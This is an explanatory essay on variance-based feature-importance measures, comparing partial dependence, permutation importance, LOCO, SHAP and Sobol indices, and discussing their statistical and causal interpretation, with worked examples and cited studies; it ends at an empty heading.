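Fel's practical reason for this change is that, in tests with real users, heat maps helped people find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. Heat maps show which parts of an image affect the classifier's output, but not which features it detects there. The benchmark scores don't measure whether a person understands the model better, which limits what we can conclude from them.

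### Which hyperparameters matter?

*An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) applies the functional ANOVA to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training a model, such as the learning rate. Hutter and colleagues collect training runs with different settings, fit a random forest that predicts performance from the settings, and decompose the forest's predictions. Each tree divides the space of settings into boxes with one prediction per box. They can therefore average over the other hyperparameters by weighting each box's prediction by the box's size, without random sampling.

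Every setting within the chosen ranges gets the same weight, although no researcher would use most of them. A common objection is that terrible settings then dominate the variance. Suppose training fails at 30% of the learning rates, with an error of 90%. At the other rates, the error is 8% if a second setting, regularisation, is on and 12% if it is off.

| | Learning rate | Regularisation | Interaction |
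|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | 99.8% | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| Errors above 12% counted as 12% | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| Only learning rates that work | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the first row, regularisation seems hardly to matter, but it is the only setting that matters to someone who already has a working learning rate. One reply to this objection is to cap bad results, as in the second row, and another is to restrict the analysis to good settings. In *PED-ANOVA*, Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023) derive a version of the functional ANOVA for any chosen part of the space, such as the settings with the best results.

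The first row is still useful at the start of a project, since it shows which setting can ruin the training. The same researcher might reasonably use the last row later.

### Manipulating partial dependence curves

A company could make its model look harmless by choosing the distribution. A PD curve depends on the background data, the rows over which we average. In the rent model $f = 4 + 3r - rk$, the PD curve for the number of rooms has a slope of 3 minus the mean distance from the centre. If all the background flats are in the centre, the slope is 3. If they are all 3 km out, the curve is flat and the PD spread is zero. This works only because the model has an interaction, since the background rows don't affect the PD spread of an additive model.

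*Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2022) showed that algorithms can alter the background data to push a PD curve towards a chosen shape without changing the model.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, changed the model instead, altering its predictions for unrealistic combinations of feature values and leaving most of its predictions for real cases unchanged. The resulting PD curves could hide discriminatory behaviour. In the rent table, for example, someone could make the PD curve horizontal by changing only the model's six predictions for flats that aren't in the data.

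A small PD spread is therefore weak evidence that a model treats people fairly, especially if the company being audited supplied the background data. Auditors should draw that data themselves, preferably from the cases on which the company actually used the model, and check how many of the PD curve's predictions are for combinations of feature values far from any real case. They should also compare the mean predictions for real people in different groups, as FIRM does, because altering the model's predictions for people who don't exist can't change those means.

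## How do variance-based measures relate to permutation importance and SHAP?

Permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance measure how much a model's accuracy falls when it loses a feature's information, so unlike variance-based measures, they need the true outcomes. If the model is correct, both kinds of score correspond to the total Sobol index, but if it isn't, they can disagree completely. SHAP doesn't need true outcomes, but it divides each prediction among the features instead of dividing the variance of the predictions.

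### Permutation importance and the total index

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, is the rise in a model's error when we shuffle one feature's values. If $X'$ is a row in which an independent draw has replaced $X_j$, then under squared error the importance is

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = E\big[(Y - f(X'))^2\big] - E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big].$$

Suppose that the model is the true regression function, so that $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero at every $X$. The error after shuffling is $\varepsilon + f(X) - f(X')$. When we square this and take the average, the cross term is zero and the noise cancels against the original error, which leaves

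$$\mathrm{PI}_j = E\big[(f(X) - f(X'))^2\big].$$

If the features are independent, $X$ and $X'$ are the same kind of pair as in Jansen's formula, so this is twice the total effect:

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = 2\,E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})\big] = 2\,T_j \operatorname{Var} f(X).$$

For $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, the three permutation importances are 2, 8 and 8.

*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proved the identity for additive functions, where the total effect is the variance of the feature's own term. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures importance as the ratio of the error after shuffling to the original error, instead of the difference between them. In the example, this ratio is 3, 9 and 9 if the noise has variance 1, but 1.5, 3 and 3 if it has variance 4. The difference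 is the same in both cases.

### Random forests and the missing factor of 2

*Random forests for global sensitivity analysis* (Vannucci, Antoniadis, Poggi and Lambert-Lacroix, 2021) established a theoretical link between a random forest's permutation importance and the total index. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) compared popular software packages and found that they define permutation importance in three different ways. It proved that, with independent features and enough data, two of these converge to twice the total effect and the third converges to the total effect.

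The third version, available in the R package randomForestSRC, shuffles the feature separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the error. Averaging over many shuffles gives $E[f(X) \mid X_{-j}]$, the mean prediction when only the other features are known. This is the best guess of $f(X)$ without $X_j$, and its squared error is half that of a random draw.

For correlated features, Bénard and colleagues split the usual permutation importance into three parts. The first is the total effect. The second is the total effect with $X_j$ drawn independently of the other features, which is the mean squared ICE spread. The third measures how far this independent draw shifts the average prediction at given values of the other features. The table shows the parts for $X_1$ when both features are normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.9.

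| Regression function | Total effect | Mean squared ICE spread | Shift | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 + X_2$ | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| $X_1X_2$ | 0.19 | 1 | 2.43 | 3.62 |

For an additive function, the parts add up to twice the squared PD spread, whatever the correlation. For the product, two thirds of the score comes from the shift, which Bénard and colleagues say has no clear interpretation.

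The result for additive functions seems to contradict simulations in which permutation importance fell as the correlation between features rose. Gregorutti and colleagues explain that whether importance falls depends on what we hold constant. Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and all variances are 1. If the features are uncorrelated, each has a coefficient of 0.5 and an importance of 0.5. If their correlation is 0.9, the regression divides the shared information between them, so both coefficients fall to 0.26 and each importance falls to 0.14. An independent third feature with a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome has an importance of 0.32 in both cases, so it moves from last place to first.

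### Leaving a feature out

LOCO compares the full model with a model fitted without the feature. Let $m(X) = E[Y \mid X]$ be the true regression function. Without $X_j$, the best possible prediction is $E[Y \mid X_{-j}]$, which equals $E[m(X) \mid X_{-j}]$. In the ideal case where both models are the best possible, the increase in squared error is

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = E\Big[\big(m(X) - E[m(X) \mid X_{-j}]\big)^2\Big] = E\big[\operatorname{Var}(m(X) \mid X_{-j})\big].$$

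This is the numerator of the total index of $m$, with conditional averaging. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) point out this connection in *Feature Importance*, and it doesn't require independent features. The same quantity is also the approximation error that Hart and Gremaud used to interpret the total index, here for the regression function instead of a fitted model.

For $X_1 + X_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, LOCO is 0.19 and permutation importance is 2. The factor of 2 explains only part of this gap, and the rest arises because the remaining feature can partly replace the missing one in LOCO. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) show in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that drawing the new values of $X_j$ from their distribution given the other features increases the error by exactly twice LOCO at any correlation.

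Verdinelli and Wasserman worry that users will conclude from a small LOCO score that the outcome hardly depends on the feature. They recommend dividing the score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In the example, this gives $0.19/0.19 = 1$, the squared coefficient. But a squared coefficient depends on the feature's units, so the features must be on a common scale before we can rank them.

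LOCO requires training a new model for each feature. For random forests, Bénard and colleagues avoid this with Sobol-MDA, which ignores the trees' splits on a feature and recomputes the predictions from the training data. Fisher and colleagues object that LOCO depends on two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. If a model uses one of two identical features, LOCO is zero for that feature, even though the model would fail if that feature's values were corrupted.

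### When the model is wrong

Suppose the truth is $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, but the fitted model is

$$f = X_1 + 0.5X_2,$$

where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. This could easily happen with 16 training rows and noise with a standard deviation of 2, since the coefficient of $X_2$ would then have a standard error of about 0.5.

The variance of the predictions is $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$, so $X_2$ accounts for 20% of it. On new data, the term $0.5X_2$ adds 0.25 to the squared error. Shuffling $X_2$ doesn't change the term's variance, and the term is still unrelated to the outcome, so it still adds 0.25. The held-out permutation importance of $X_2$ is therefore 0.

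Both scores are correct, because $X_2$ changes the predictions but doesn't make them more accurate. When a feature has a large variance share but no held-out permutation importance, the model may have fitted noise.

We would miss this warning if we shuffled the training data. Least squares makes the training errors uncorrelated with the features, so the earlier argument applies and $X_2$ gets an importance of about $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$.

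For any model with independent features, permutation importance under squared error is

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = 2\,E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(m(X), f(X) \mid X_{-j})\big].$$

This holds because shuffling an independent feature doesn't change the distribution of the predictions, only how well they match the outcomes. The total effect is the variance of the model's response to $X_j$, while permutation importance is twice the covariance of that response with the true one. In a linear model, a feature with variance 1, true coefficient $\beta$ and fitted coefficient $b$ contributes $b^2$ to the variance and has a permutation importance of $2b\beta$:

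| True coefficient | Fitted coefficient | Contribution to variance | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

A negative importance means that the model would do better with shuffled values, because it has the direction of the effect wrong.

LOCO also becomes ambiguous when a model overfits. In the example above, the correct value for $X_2$ is 0. If we refit the model without $X_2$ and the new model is $X_1$, the error on new data falls by 0.25, so the difference in error is $-0.25$. Verdinelli and Wasserman's estimator instead averages the squared difference between the two models' predictions, which gives $+0.25$.

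### What SHAP divides

SHAP explains why the prediction for one case differs from the mean prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed it in 2017, using the same rule from game theory as Shapley effects. We reveal the case's feature values one at a time and, after each step, average the prediction over the features still unknown. The SHAP value of $X_j$ is the change in this average when we reveal $X_j$, averaged over all orders. We can average over the unknown features using either their marginal distribution or their conditional distribution given the revealed values.

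Enouen and Liu write the result in terms of the functional ANOVA:

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{A \ni j} \frac{f_A(x_A)}{|A|}.$$

A feature's SHAP value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it. With independent features, the SHAP values of an additive model are therefore its main effects. If $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ and the features are independent with mean 0, the SHAP value of $X_1$ is $X_1$, and the SHAP values of $X_2$ and $X_3$ are both $X_2X_3$.

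Equal sharing can give a person a nonzero SHAP value for a feature that makes no difference to their prediction. In the measles model, an unexposed person has no risk whether or not they are immune. But an unexposed, immune person gets a SHAP value of $-0.2175 + 0.2175/2 \approx -0.109$ for immunity, as if it had lowered their risk by 11 percentage points. The value compares this person with an average that includes exposed people, so it doesn't measure what would happen if only their immunity changed.

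SHAP values also don't show whether an effect comes from an interaction. If $X_2 = X_3 = 1$, the functions $2X_2X_3$ and $X_2 + X_3$ both give each feature a SHAP value of 1. Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model on the same data. If that model is as accurate as the black box, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset.

### From SHAP values to a global ranking

Analysts usually turn SHAP values into a global score by averaging their absolute sizes over the data. To compare this with variance-based scores, it helps to look at the average of the squares first. With independent features, the pieces of the functional ANOVA are uncorrelated, so

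$$E[\phi_j(X)^2] = \sum_{A \ni j} \frac{V_A}{|A|^2}.$$

Splitting an interaction equally between two features gives each feature half of the interaction's value but only a quarter of its variance. The next table shows how much of a variance component $V_A$ each score assigns to each feature involved.

| Score | Main effect | Interaction of two | Interaction of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared PD spread | 1 | 0 | 0 |
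| Mean squared SHAP | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| Shapley effect × $\operatorname{Var} f(X)$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Total effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance, correct model | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ with features of variance 1, the mean squared SHAP values are all 1, while the total effects are 1, 4 and 4. If the features are normal, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.80, 0.64 and 0.64, so $X_1$ ranks first despite having the smallest total effect. Mean absolute SHAP is still nonzero for $X_2$ and $X_3$, whose PD curves are flat.

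The two approaches can disagree even without interactions, because variance gives more weight to large, rare effects. The mutation from the previous section, which 1% of patients have, raises the predicted risk by 5. Its PD spread, weighted by how common the mutation is, is 0.50, but its mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.10. A normally distributed feature with a coefficient of 0.3 and a variance of 1 has a PD spread of 0.30 and a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.24, so it ranks below the mutation by PD spread but above it by SHAP.

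When features are correlated, SHAP values, like the other measures, depend on whether we average over the features' marginal or conditional distribution. For example, if $f = X_1$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, marginal SHAP assigns $X_2$ a value of 0, while conditional SHAP assigns it $0.45X_2$.

### A common framework

Fumagalli and colleagues sort explanation methods by three choices:

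- **The quantity explained.** It can be a single prediction, the variance of the predictions, or the model's expected error, which they call risk.
- **The average over unknown features.** It can be marginal or conditional, or a fixed baseline value can replace each unknown feature.
- **The treatment of interactions.** A pure effect measures what a feature adds when no other feature is known, so it leaves them out. A full effect measures what it adds when all the others are known, so it includes them. A partial effect gives the feature a share of each interaction, as Shapley values do.

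We can place the main measures in this scheme:

| Measure | Quantity explained | Average | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared PD spread | variance | marginal | pure |
| Squared FIRM | variance | conditional | pure |
| Total effect | variance | conditional | full |
| Shapley effects | variance | conditional | partial |
| Permutation importance | risk | marginal | full |
| LOCO | risk | conditional | full |
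| SHAP | single prediction | any of the three | partial |

One of their examples shows how much the treatment of interactions can matter. A language model classified the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" as positive. The word "but" had a negative pure effect, because on its own it made the review seem worse, and a positive full effect, because together with the other words it helped reverse the meaning of "bad".

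The scheme is less exact for permutation importance. Fumagalli and colleagues define risk by averaging the predictions over the unknown feature before computing the error, as the version in randomForestSRC does. Most software computes the error for each shuffled row first, then averages the errors. For a correct model, the two scores differ only by a factor of 2. For the overfitted model $X_1 + 0.5X_2$, averaging the predictions first removes the harmful $0.5X_2$ term, so $X_2$ gets a score of $-0.25$ instead of 0.

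In Zhu and Apley's simulation with four features, permutation importance and SHAP agreed on the ranking for the neural network but not for the random forest. Fumagalli and colleagues found large differences even when explaining one prediction from a correctly specified linear model with four features, one of which had no effect. When the features were uncorrelated, marginal and conditional averaging gave the same results. At a correlation of 0.9, the pure effects with conditional averaging were equally high for all four features, including the irrelevant one, while the full effects were small.

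## What do the measures reveal about the process that generated the data?

Suppose a hospital's model gives age a high importance score for predicting blood pressure. The score might mean that the model's predictions vary with age, which is a claim about the fitted model $f$. It might mean that blood pressure varies with age among real patients, which is a claim about the regression function $m(X) = E[Y \mid X]$, the mean outcome among real cases with given feature values. Or it might mean that ageing raises blood pressure, which is a claim about the causal mechanism, which determines what happens to $Y$ when something changes a feature.

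A variance-based score describes $f$. It also describes $m$ if $f$ is close to $m$ at all the feature values where we evaluate the model to compute the score. To get from $m$ to the mechanism, we need to know which features affect which others, and we can rarely learn this from data alone. We need both steps for a model fitted to hospital records, but an engineer who studies a simulator can skip them because the simulator is the mechanism of interest.

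### From the model to the regression function

Suppose first that the fit is perfect, so $f = m$, the best possible predictor under squared error. The average of $m$ over all cases with the same $X_j$ is the mean outcome in that group, $E[Y \mid X_j]$. Therefore

$$S_j \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var} m(X)}{\operatorname{Var} Y} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid X_j])}{\operatorname{Var} Y}.$$

The right-hand side is the $R^2$ of the best model that uses only $X_j$. By the LOCO identity, multiplying $T_j$ by the same ratio gives the $R^2$ that the best model loses without $X_j$. For example, if the features together explain half of the variance of $Y$, and $X_j$ has a first-order index of 0.3 and a total index of 0.1, then $X_j$ alone predicts 15% of the variance of $Y$ and adds 5 percentage points to what the other features predict. Both interpretations also hold for correlated features,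 as long as we use conditional averages. The squared PD spread measures how much $X_j$ predicts by itself only if the features are independent.

A real model $f$ is never exactly $m$, but we can bound the error in its conditional scores. If the $R^2$ of $f$ is $\delta$ below the best possible value, then the mean squared difference between $f$ and $m$ is $\delta \operatorname{Var} Y$. As with surrogate models, it follows that the FIRM of $f$ is within $\sqrt{\delta}$ standard deviations of $Y$ of the FIRM of $m$, and the same bound holds for the square root of the total effect. With $\delta = 0.01$, both are correct to within 0.1 standard deviations of $Y$. However, we rarely know the best possible $R^2$. The PD spread has no such guarantee when features are correlated, because it also depends on predictions away from the data.

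Zhu and Apley think the most we can ask of an importance measure is that it describe the available $f$ accurately, so they don't regard a poor fit as a fault of the measure. That is reasonable for someone auditing the model, but a scientist who wants to learn about patients also has to worry about the fit.

### Claims about association

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) classifies FIRM, the PD spread and Sobol indices as descriptions of a model, because they are calculated without the true outcomes. It then works out what we can infer about the data from scores based on prediction error.

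A feature can be associated with $Y$ on its own or given all the other features. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, gives the example of a doctor with several biomarkers. One of them may predict the disease well on its own, yet add nothing once the doctor has the other results. A feature can also be useless on its own but informative given the others. Let $Y$ be 1 if exactly one of two coin flips is heads. Neither flip alone helps predict $Y$, but the two together determine it. No single score can therefore establish both kinds of association.

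| Score that isn't zero | What it shows about $X_j$ | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a model with $X_j$ alone | associated with $Y$ | best possible models |
| LOCO | associated with $Y$, given all the other features | best possible models |
| Conditional permutation importance | associated with $Y$, given all the other features | new values follow the correct conditional distribution |
| Permutation importance | associated with $Y$ | $X_j$ is independent of the other features, given $Y$ |

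For the best models under squared error, the first score is the squared FIRM of $m$ and the second is the total effect of $m$. The first two rows therefore also show which conclusions FIRM and the total index can support if the model is accurate.

The condition for permutation importance can fail even when the features are independent. In the coin example, the two flips are independent, but once we know $Y$, each flip determines the other, so the condition fails. Both flips have large permutation importance in a perfect model, although neither is associated with $Y$ on its own.

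A score of zero does not prove that $Y$ is independent of a feature. Suppose $X_2$ determines the mean of $Y$, and $X_1$ only affects how widely $Y$ varies around that mean. The best prediction under squared error ignores $X_1$, so the FIRM, total index and LOCO of $X_1$ are all zero. These measures would miss a drug that made patients' blood pressure less stable without changing the average. Ewald and colleagues show that a zero LOCO does prove conditional independence if we have the best possible models and measure error by cross-entropy, which scores the whole predicted distribution.

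Even an accurate model can contain effects that are absent from the data. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ were almost identical and unrelated to $Y$. A linear model with pairwise interactions reached an $R^2$ of 0.997 on test data, yet it contained the term $0.36X_1 - 0.36X_2$. The two parts almost cancel in every row, so the term barely reduces accuracy, and fitting the model to the training data does little to remove it. Permutation importance wrongly marked both features as relevant. The PD spread would too, since the term gives each feature a spread of about 0.36. The term adds practically nothing to their FIRM or total index, because both measures use conditional averages, in which the two features stay almost equal.

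### Can a fitted model recover known indices?

Vannucci tested her PD-based estimator of the first-order index on functions with known indices. She drew 1,000 training rows and 1,000 test rows, fitted a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, and repeated this 500 times. The table gives the mean estimates for the Ishigami function.

| | True index | Neural network | Random forest | Boosted trees |
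|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.314 | 0.324 | 0.432 | 0.335 |
| $X_2$ | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.380 | 0.426 |
| $X_3$ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Vannucci writes that the estimator ranks the features correctly with all three learners, but with the random forest it reverses the top two. Random variation can't explain the reversal, because the forest's estimates had a standard deviation of only about 0.02 across repetitions.

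The forest's settings probably explain it. With three features, each split could consider only one feature, chosen at random, and averaging 500 such trees gives a heavily smoothed function. The main effect of $X_2$ goes through two full cycles over its range and that of $X_1$ only one, so smoothing flattens $X_2$ more. The forest's three indices also sum to 0.82 instead of 0.76, which suggests it lost part of the interaction between $X_1$ and $X_3$. A weaker interaction reduces the total variance, which raises the main effects' shares.

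The ranking was correct for her other main test function, the Sobol' G-function, which has eight features, but all three learners overestimated its largest index, which is 0.717. The neural network gave 0.747, the boosted trees 0.782 and the forest 0.822. Increasing the training set from 200 to 2,000 rows reduced the errors of all three learners, but the forest still had a moderate bias. Vannucci proves that the estimates converge to the true indices if the features are independent and the learner converges to the true function. A user with one dataset can't easily check the second condition.

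### Learner bias and refitting variance

*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) defines the true PD curve as the PD curve of $m$. A fitted model's PD curve can differ from it for three reasons. First, the learner may be biased, so its curves are wrong even when averaged over many training sets, as with Vannucci's forest. Second, the curve changes from one training set to another, which is refitting variance. Third, averaging over a limited number of rows adds sampling error, as in the estimation of Sobol indices. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) applies the same breakdown to SHAP.

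Molnar and colleagues prove that an unbiased learner gives an unbiased PD curve, but the spread of that curve can still be biased. If a fitted curve is the true curve plus random error with mean zero, its variance is on average the variance of the true curve plus the variance of the error. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, a feature with a true spread of 1 gets an estimate of about 1.005, which hardly matters, but an irrelevant feature gets about 0.1 instead of 0.

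To measure refitting variance, Molnar and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Refit the model about 15 times on random samples of the data, and compute the PD curve each time from the rows left out.
2. At each point of the curve, take the mean and the variance of the 15 heights.
3. Multiply the variance by $\frac{1}{15} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}$ and use the result to build a confidence interval around the mean.

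The usual factor for the variance of a mean is $\frac{1}{15}$ alone. The second term roughly corrects for the many rows that the 15 training sets share. With 63.2% of the rows in each training set, this correction makes the interval about three times as wide.

In their simulations, the uncorrected 95% intervals for PD curves contained the target only 33% to 59% of the time, depending on the learner and the sampling method. The corrected intervals contained it 80% to 98% of the time. With more than about 20 refits, the intervals became too narrow again because the refits kept reusing the same data.

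These intervals are meant to cover the learner's average curve, which may differ from the true one. When Molnar and colleagues fitted linear models to a curved function and drew fresh data for every refit, the intervals still covered the average curve 95% of the time, even though that curve was wrong. Refitting the same learner can't reveal this bias, but comparing quite different learners sometimes can.

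They also applied the method to 918 patients, using random forests to predict heart disease and permutation importance with conditional sampling to score the features. The slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram (ECG) and the type of chest pain ranked highest, both in a single forest and in the average of 15 refits. But the single forest also ranked cholesterol and the resting ECG highly, while the average ranked sex and another ECG measurement next. Only the top two features had intervals that excluded zero. The single forest's PD curve for age had a bump at around 50 that was smoother in the average curve, so the bump was probably at least partly an accident of that one fit.

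Such intervals can also show where the data are too sparse. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), a researcher uses students' Portuguese grades to predict their mathematics grades. Including model error makes the interval wide for Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17, so data on more students with such grades would help most.

Published studies often report only a ranking. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) looked at 2021 articles in Nature-group journals that mentioned feature importance, and found that all of them reported either the top features or their relative importance. They compare every pair of features with a statistical test, correct for the number of tests, and give each feature a range of possible ranks. For example, if a feature scores significantly below two others and significantly above one, its range excludes the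 top two ranks and last place. They keep the trained model fixed, so the ranges don't include refitting variance or learner bias. The ranges therefore describe how reliable the ranking is for this model, and the ranking for the population may be much less reliable.

### Importance without a particular model

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines importance without reference to any fitted model. Its measure is the version of LOCO in which the models with and without the feature are both the best possible. If we measure accuracy by $R^2$, the importance equals $T_j \operatorname{Var} m(X) / \operatorname{Var} Y$. The definition also works for groups of features and for other measures of accuracy, such as the share of cases a classifier gets right.

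To estimate it, we still have to fit flexible models with and without $X_j$ and compare their $R^2$ on held-out rows. To use all the data, we divide the rows into several parts and test on each part once.

Small errors in the fitted models have little effect on the estimate. Since $m$ has the highest possible $R^2$, a small departure from it lowers $R^2$ only in proportion to the square of that departure. A model that typically misses $m$ by 10% of the standard deviation of $Y$ has an $R^2$ only 1 percentage point lower. Williamson and colleagues show that if the models' errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, they have a negligible effect on the estimate in large samples. An ordinary 95% confidence interval then works, even with complicated learners.

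That interval fails for a feature with no importance. The two models then approach the same function, most of the sampling noise in their $R^2$ values cancels, and the usual formula for the standard error no longer applies. To prevent the cancellation, Williamson and colleagues compute the two $R^2$ values on separate halves of the data, which gives a valid test of zero importance but a less precise estimate. They also suggest testing whether importance exceeds a threshold that matters in practice, because even trivial importance becomes statistically significant in a large enough dataset.

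Recent work builds on this framework. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same definition of population importance, and *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) adapts one of the proofs to its own measure.

Ewald and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure of having found the best possible predictor. Williamson and colleagues approximate it by combining many learners into one. Ewald and colleagues find this understandable but worry about relying on the most complex models, which contain almost unrestricted interactions.

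### Accurate models that disagree

Suppose $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, where the noise and both features have variance 1, and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.99 with $X_1$. The model $f = X_1$ has an $R^2$ of 0.50 and the model $f = X_2$ has an $R^2$ of 0.49. With a few hundred test rows, we could easily prefer the wrong one. As with the lasso, the two models give $X_1$ similar FIRM values but very different PD spreads, 1 and 0. The similar FIRM values agree with the earlier bound, since two nearly optimal models must have similar conditional scores. The total effects of $X_1$ are also close, at 0.02 and 0, but so small that an analyst might discard either feature.

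The Rashomon set is the set of all models with nearly the best accuracy. Fisher and colleagues proposed computing a feature's importance for every model in such a set and reporting the smallest and largest values. In the example, the PD spread of $X_1$ would range from 0 to at least 1, which shows that the data can't separate the two features. Ewald and colleagues describe later methods that plot the scores of many good models or combine them into one distribution. These methods rely on some of the models reflecting the real process, but a set drawn from a single class of models, such as decision trees, may contain none that do.

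Vannucci's analysis of the US health survey NHANES shows how much scores can vary between learners on real data. She predicted systolic blood pressure from age and seven other features for 4,178 people, and repeated the analysis on 100 random splits. Age came first every time by a wide margin, but its mean first-order index was 0.64 for the random forest, 0.57 for the neural network and 0.40 for the boosted trees. These differences are much larger than the variation between splits, which had a standard deviation of about 0.03. One possible reason is that each index is a share of the variance of its own model's predictions. A learner that fits more noise has more variance in its predictions, which lowers the share due to age.

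The other rankings were less stable. Direct cholesterol ranked second for the neural network, with an index of 0.087, and sixth for the forest, with 0.017. Vannucci presents the survey as an illustration and draws no medical conclusions from it.

She also computed a new score, the trigger index, which measures how much a model's accuracy depends on having the feature. She trained a model on each of 100 random subsets of the features, then added or removed $X_j$ and retrained. The index is the average squared change in prediction error, divided by four times the variance of the error across subsets. For the forest, total cholesterol ranked fourth by mean absolute SHAP but seventh by the trigger index, and sleep ranked last by SHAP but fourth by the trigger index. I would not read much into these differences in rank, because age had a trigger index of 0.89 and the other seven features all lay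 between 0.01 and 0.03.

### From prediction to cause

Even if we knew the regression function exactly, a feature's importance for prediction could be very different from its causal effect. Vannucci's first simulation with correlated features shows this clearly. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and

$$X_3 = 0.7X_1 + \varepsilon_3, \qquad X_4 = 0.7X_2 + \varepsilon_4, \qquad Y = 3X_3 + 3X_4 + \varepsilon_Y,$$

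where $X_1$, $X_2$ and all the noise terms have variance 1. We could think of $X_1$ as salt intake, $X_3$ as blood pressure and $Y$ as strain on the heart. Salt affects the heart here only through blood pressure.

The regression function is $m = 3X_3 + 3X_4$. $X_3$ and $X_4$ each have variance $0.49 + 1 = 1.49$, so the variance of $m$ is $2 \times 9 \times 1.49 = 26.82$. Among cases with $X_1 = t$, the mean of $X_3$ is $0.7t$ and the mean outcome is $2.1t$. The first-order index of $X_1$ is therefore $2.1^2/26.82 = 0.16$.

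| | Squared PD spread / variance | First-order index | Total index | Rise in $Y$ if we raise the feature by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 2.1 |
| $X_3$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 3 |

Vannucci's PD-based estimates were at most 0.003 for $X_1$ and between 0.47 and 0.56 for $X_3$. She counts this as a success because the estimator separates features that affect $Y$ directly from those that act through other features. But a doctor who concluded that salt ($X_1$) doesn't matter would be wrong, since raising $X_1$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 2.1. Joshua Loftus's lecture slides describe PD plots as holding all other features constant or assuming that the features are independent. Holding blood pressure constant removes the only path by which salt affects $Y$.

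Learner bias can also distort estimates of the direct effects. In a second simulation, six features affected $Y$ only through a seventh, so the correct value for the seventh was 1. The boosted trees gave 1.05 and the neural network 1.09, but the random forest gave only 0.65. The forest was set to choose each split from just two of the seven features, so many splits had to use one of the other six in place of $X_7$, which probably flattened the curve for $X_7$.

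### When is a PD curve causal?

Molnar and colleagues note that a PD curve can estimate a causal effect under certain conditions, and cite work by Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie from 2021. Zhao and Hastie observed that the formula for the PD curve is the same as one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses to calculate the effects of interventions. It gives the causal effect of $X_j$ under these conditions:

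- The other features account for every common cause of $X_j$ and $Y$, and don't themselves create a spurious link between the two.
- $X_j$ doesn't affect any of the other features.
- The model is close to $m$ at every combination of values that the curve uses, so those combinations must occur in the data.

Under the first condition, people with the same values of the other features are comparable, whatever their $X_j$. So if we set $X_j$ to $t$ for everyone, the mean outcome among people with other features $X_{-j}$ is $m(t, X_{-j})$. Under the second condition, setting $X_j$ doesn't change the distribution of the other features, so the mean outcome for the whole population is $E[m(t, X_{-j})]$, which is the PD curve of $m$ at $t$.

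In the salt example, the curve for $X_3$ meets these conditions and has the correct slope of 3. The curve for $X_1$ fails the second one because $X_1$ affects $X_3$. If we leave $X_3$ out and fit a new model to $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$, the regression function becomes $2.1X_1 + 3X_4$, and the PD curve of $X_1$ has the correct slope of 2.1. But we can't get the effect of $X_3$ from this model. It is usually a mistake to read the causal effects of all the features from a single model, because each effect may require a different set of other features.

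The trigger index doesn't solve this problem either. In another of Vannucci's simulations, $X_1$ affects $Y$ only through three other features, and raising $X_1$ by 1 raises $Y$ by 6.3. Its trigger index was 0.27 for the random forest. When she replaced one of the three linear effects on $Y$ with a quadratic one, the index fell to 0.05, although raising $X_1$ from 0 to 1 would still raise $Y$ by 5.67 on average. The index fell because $X_1$ had become a poorer substitute for the other features in prediction, which is weak evidence about its causal effect.

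### Unmeasured causes

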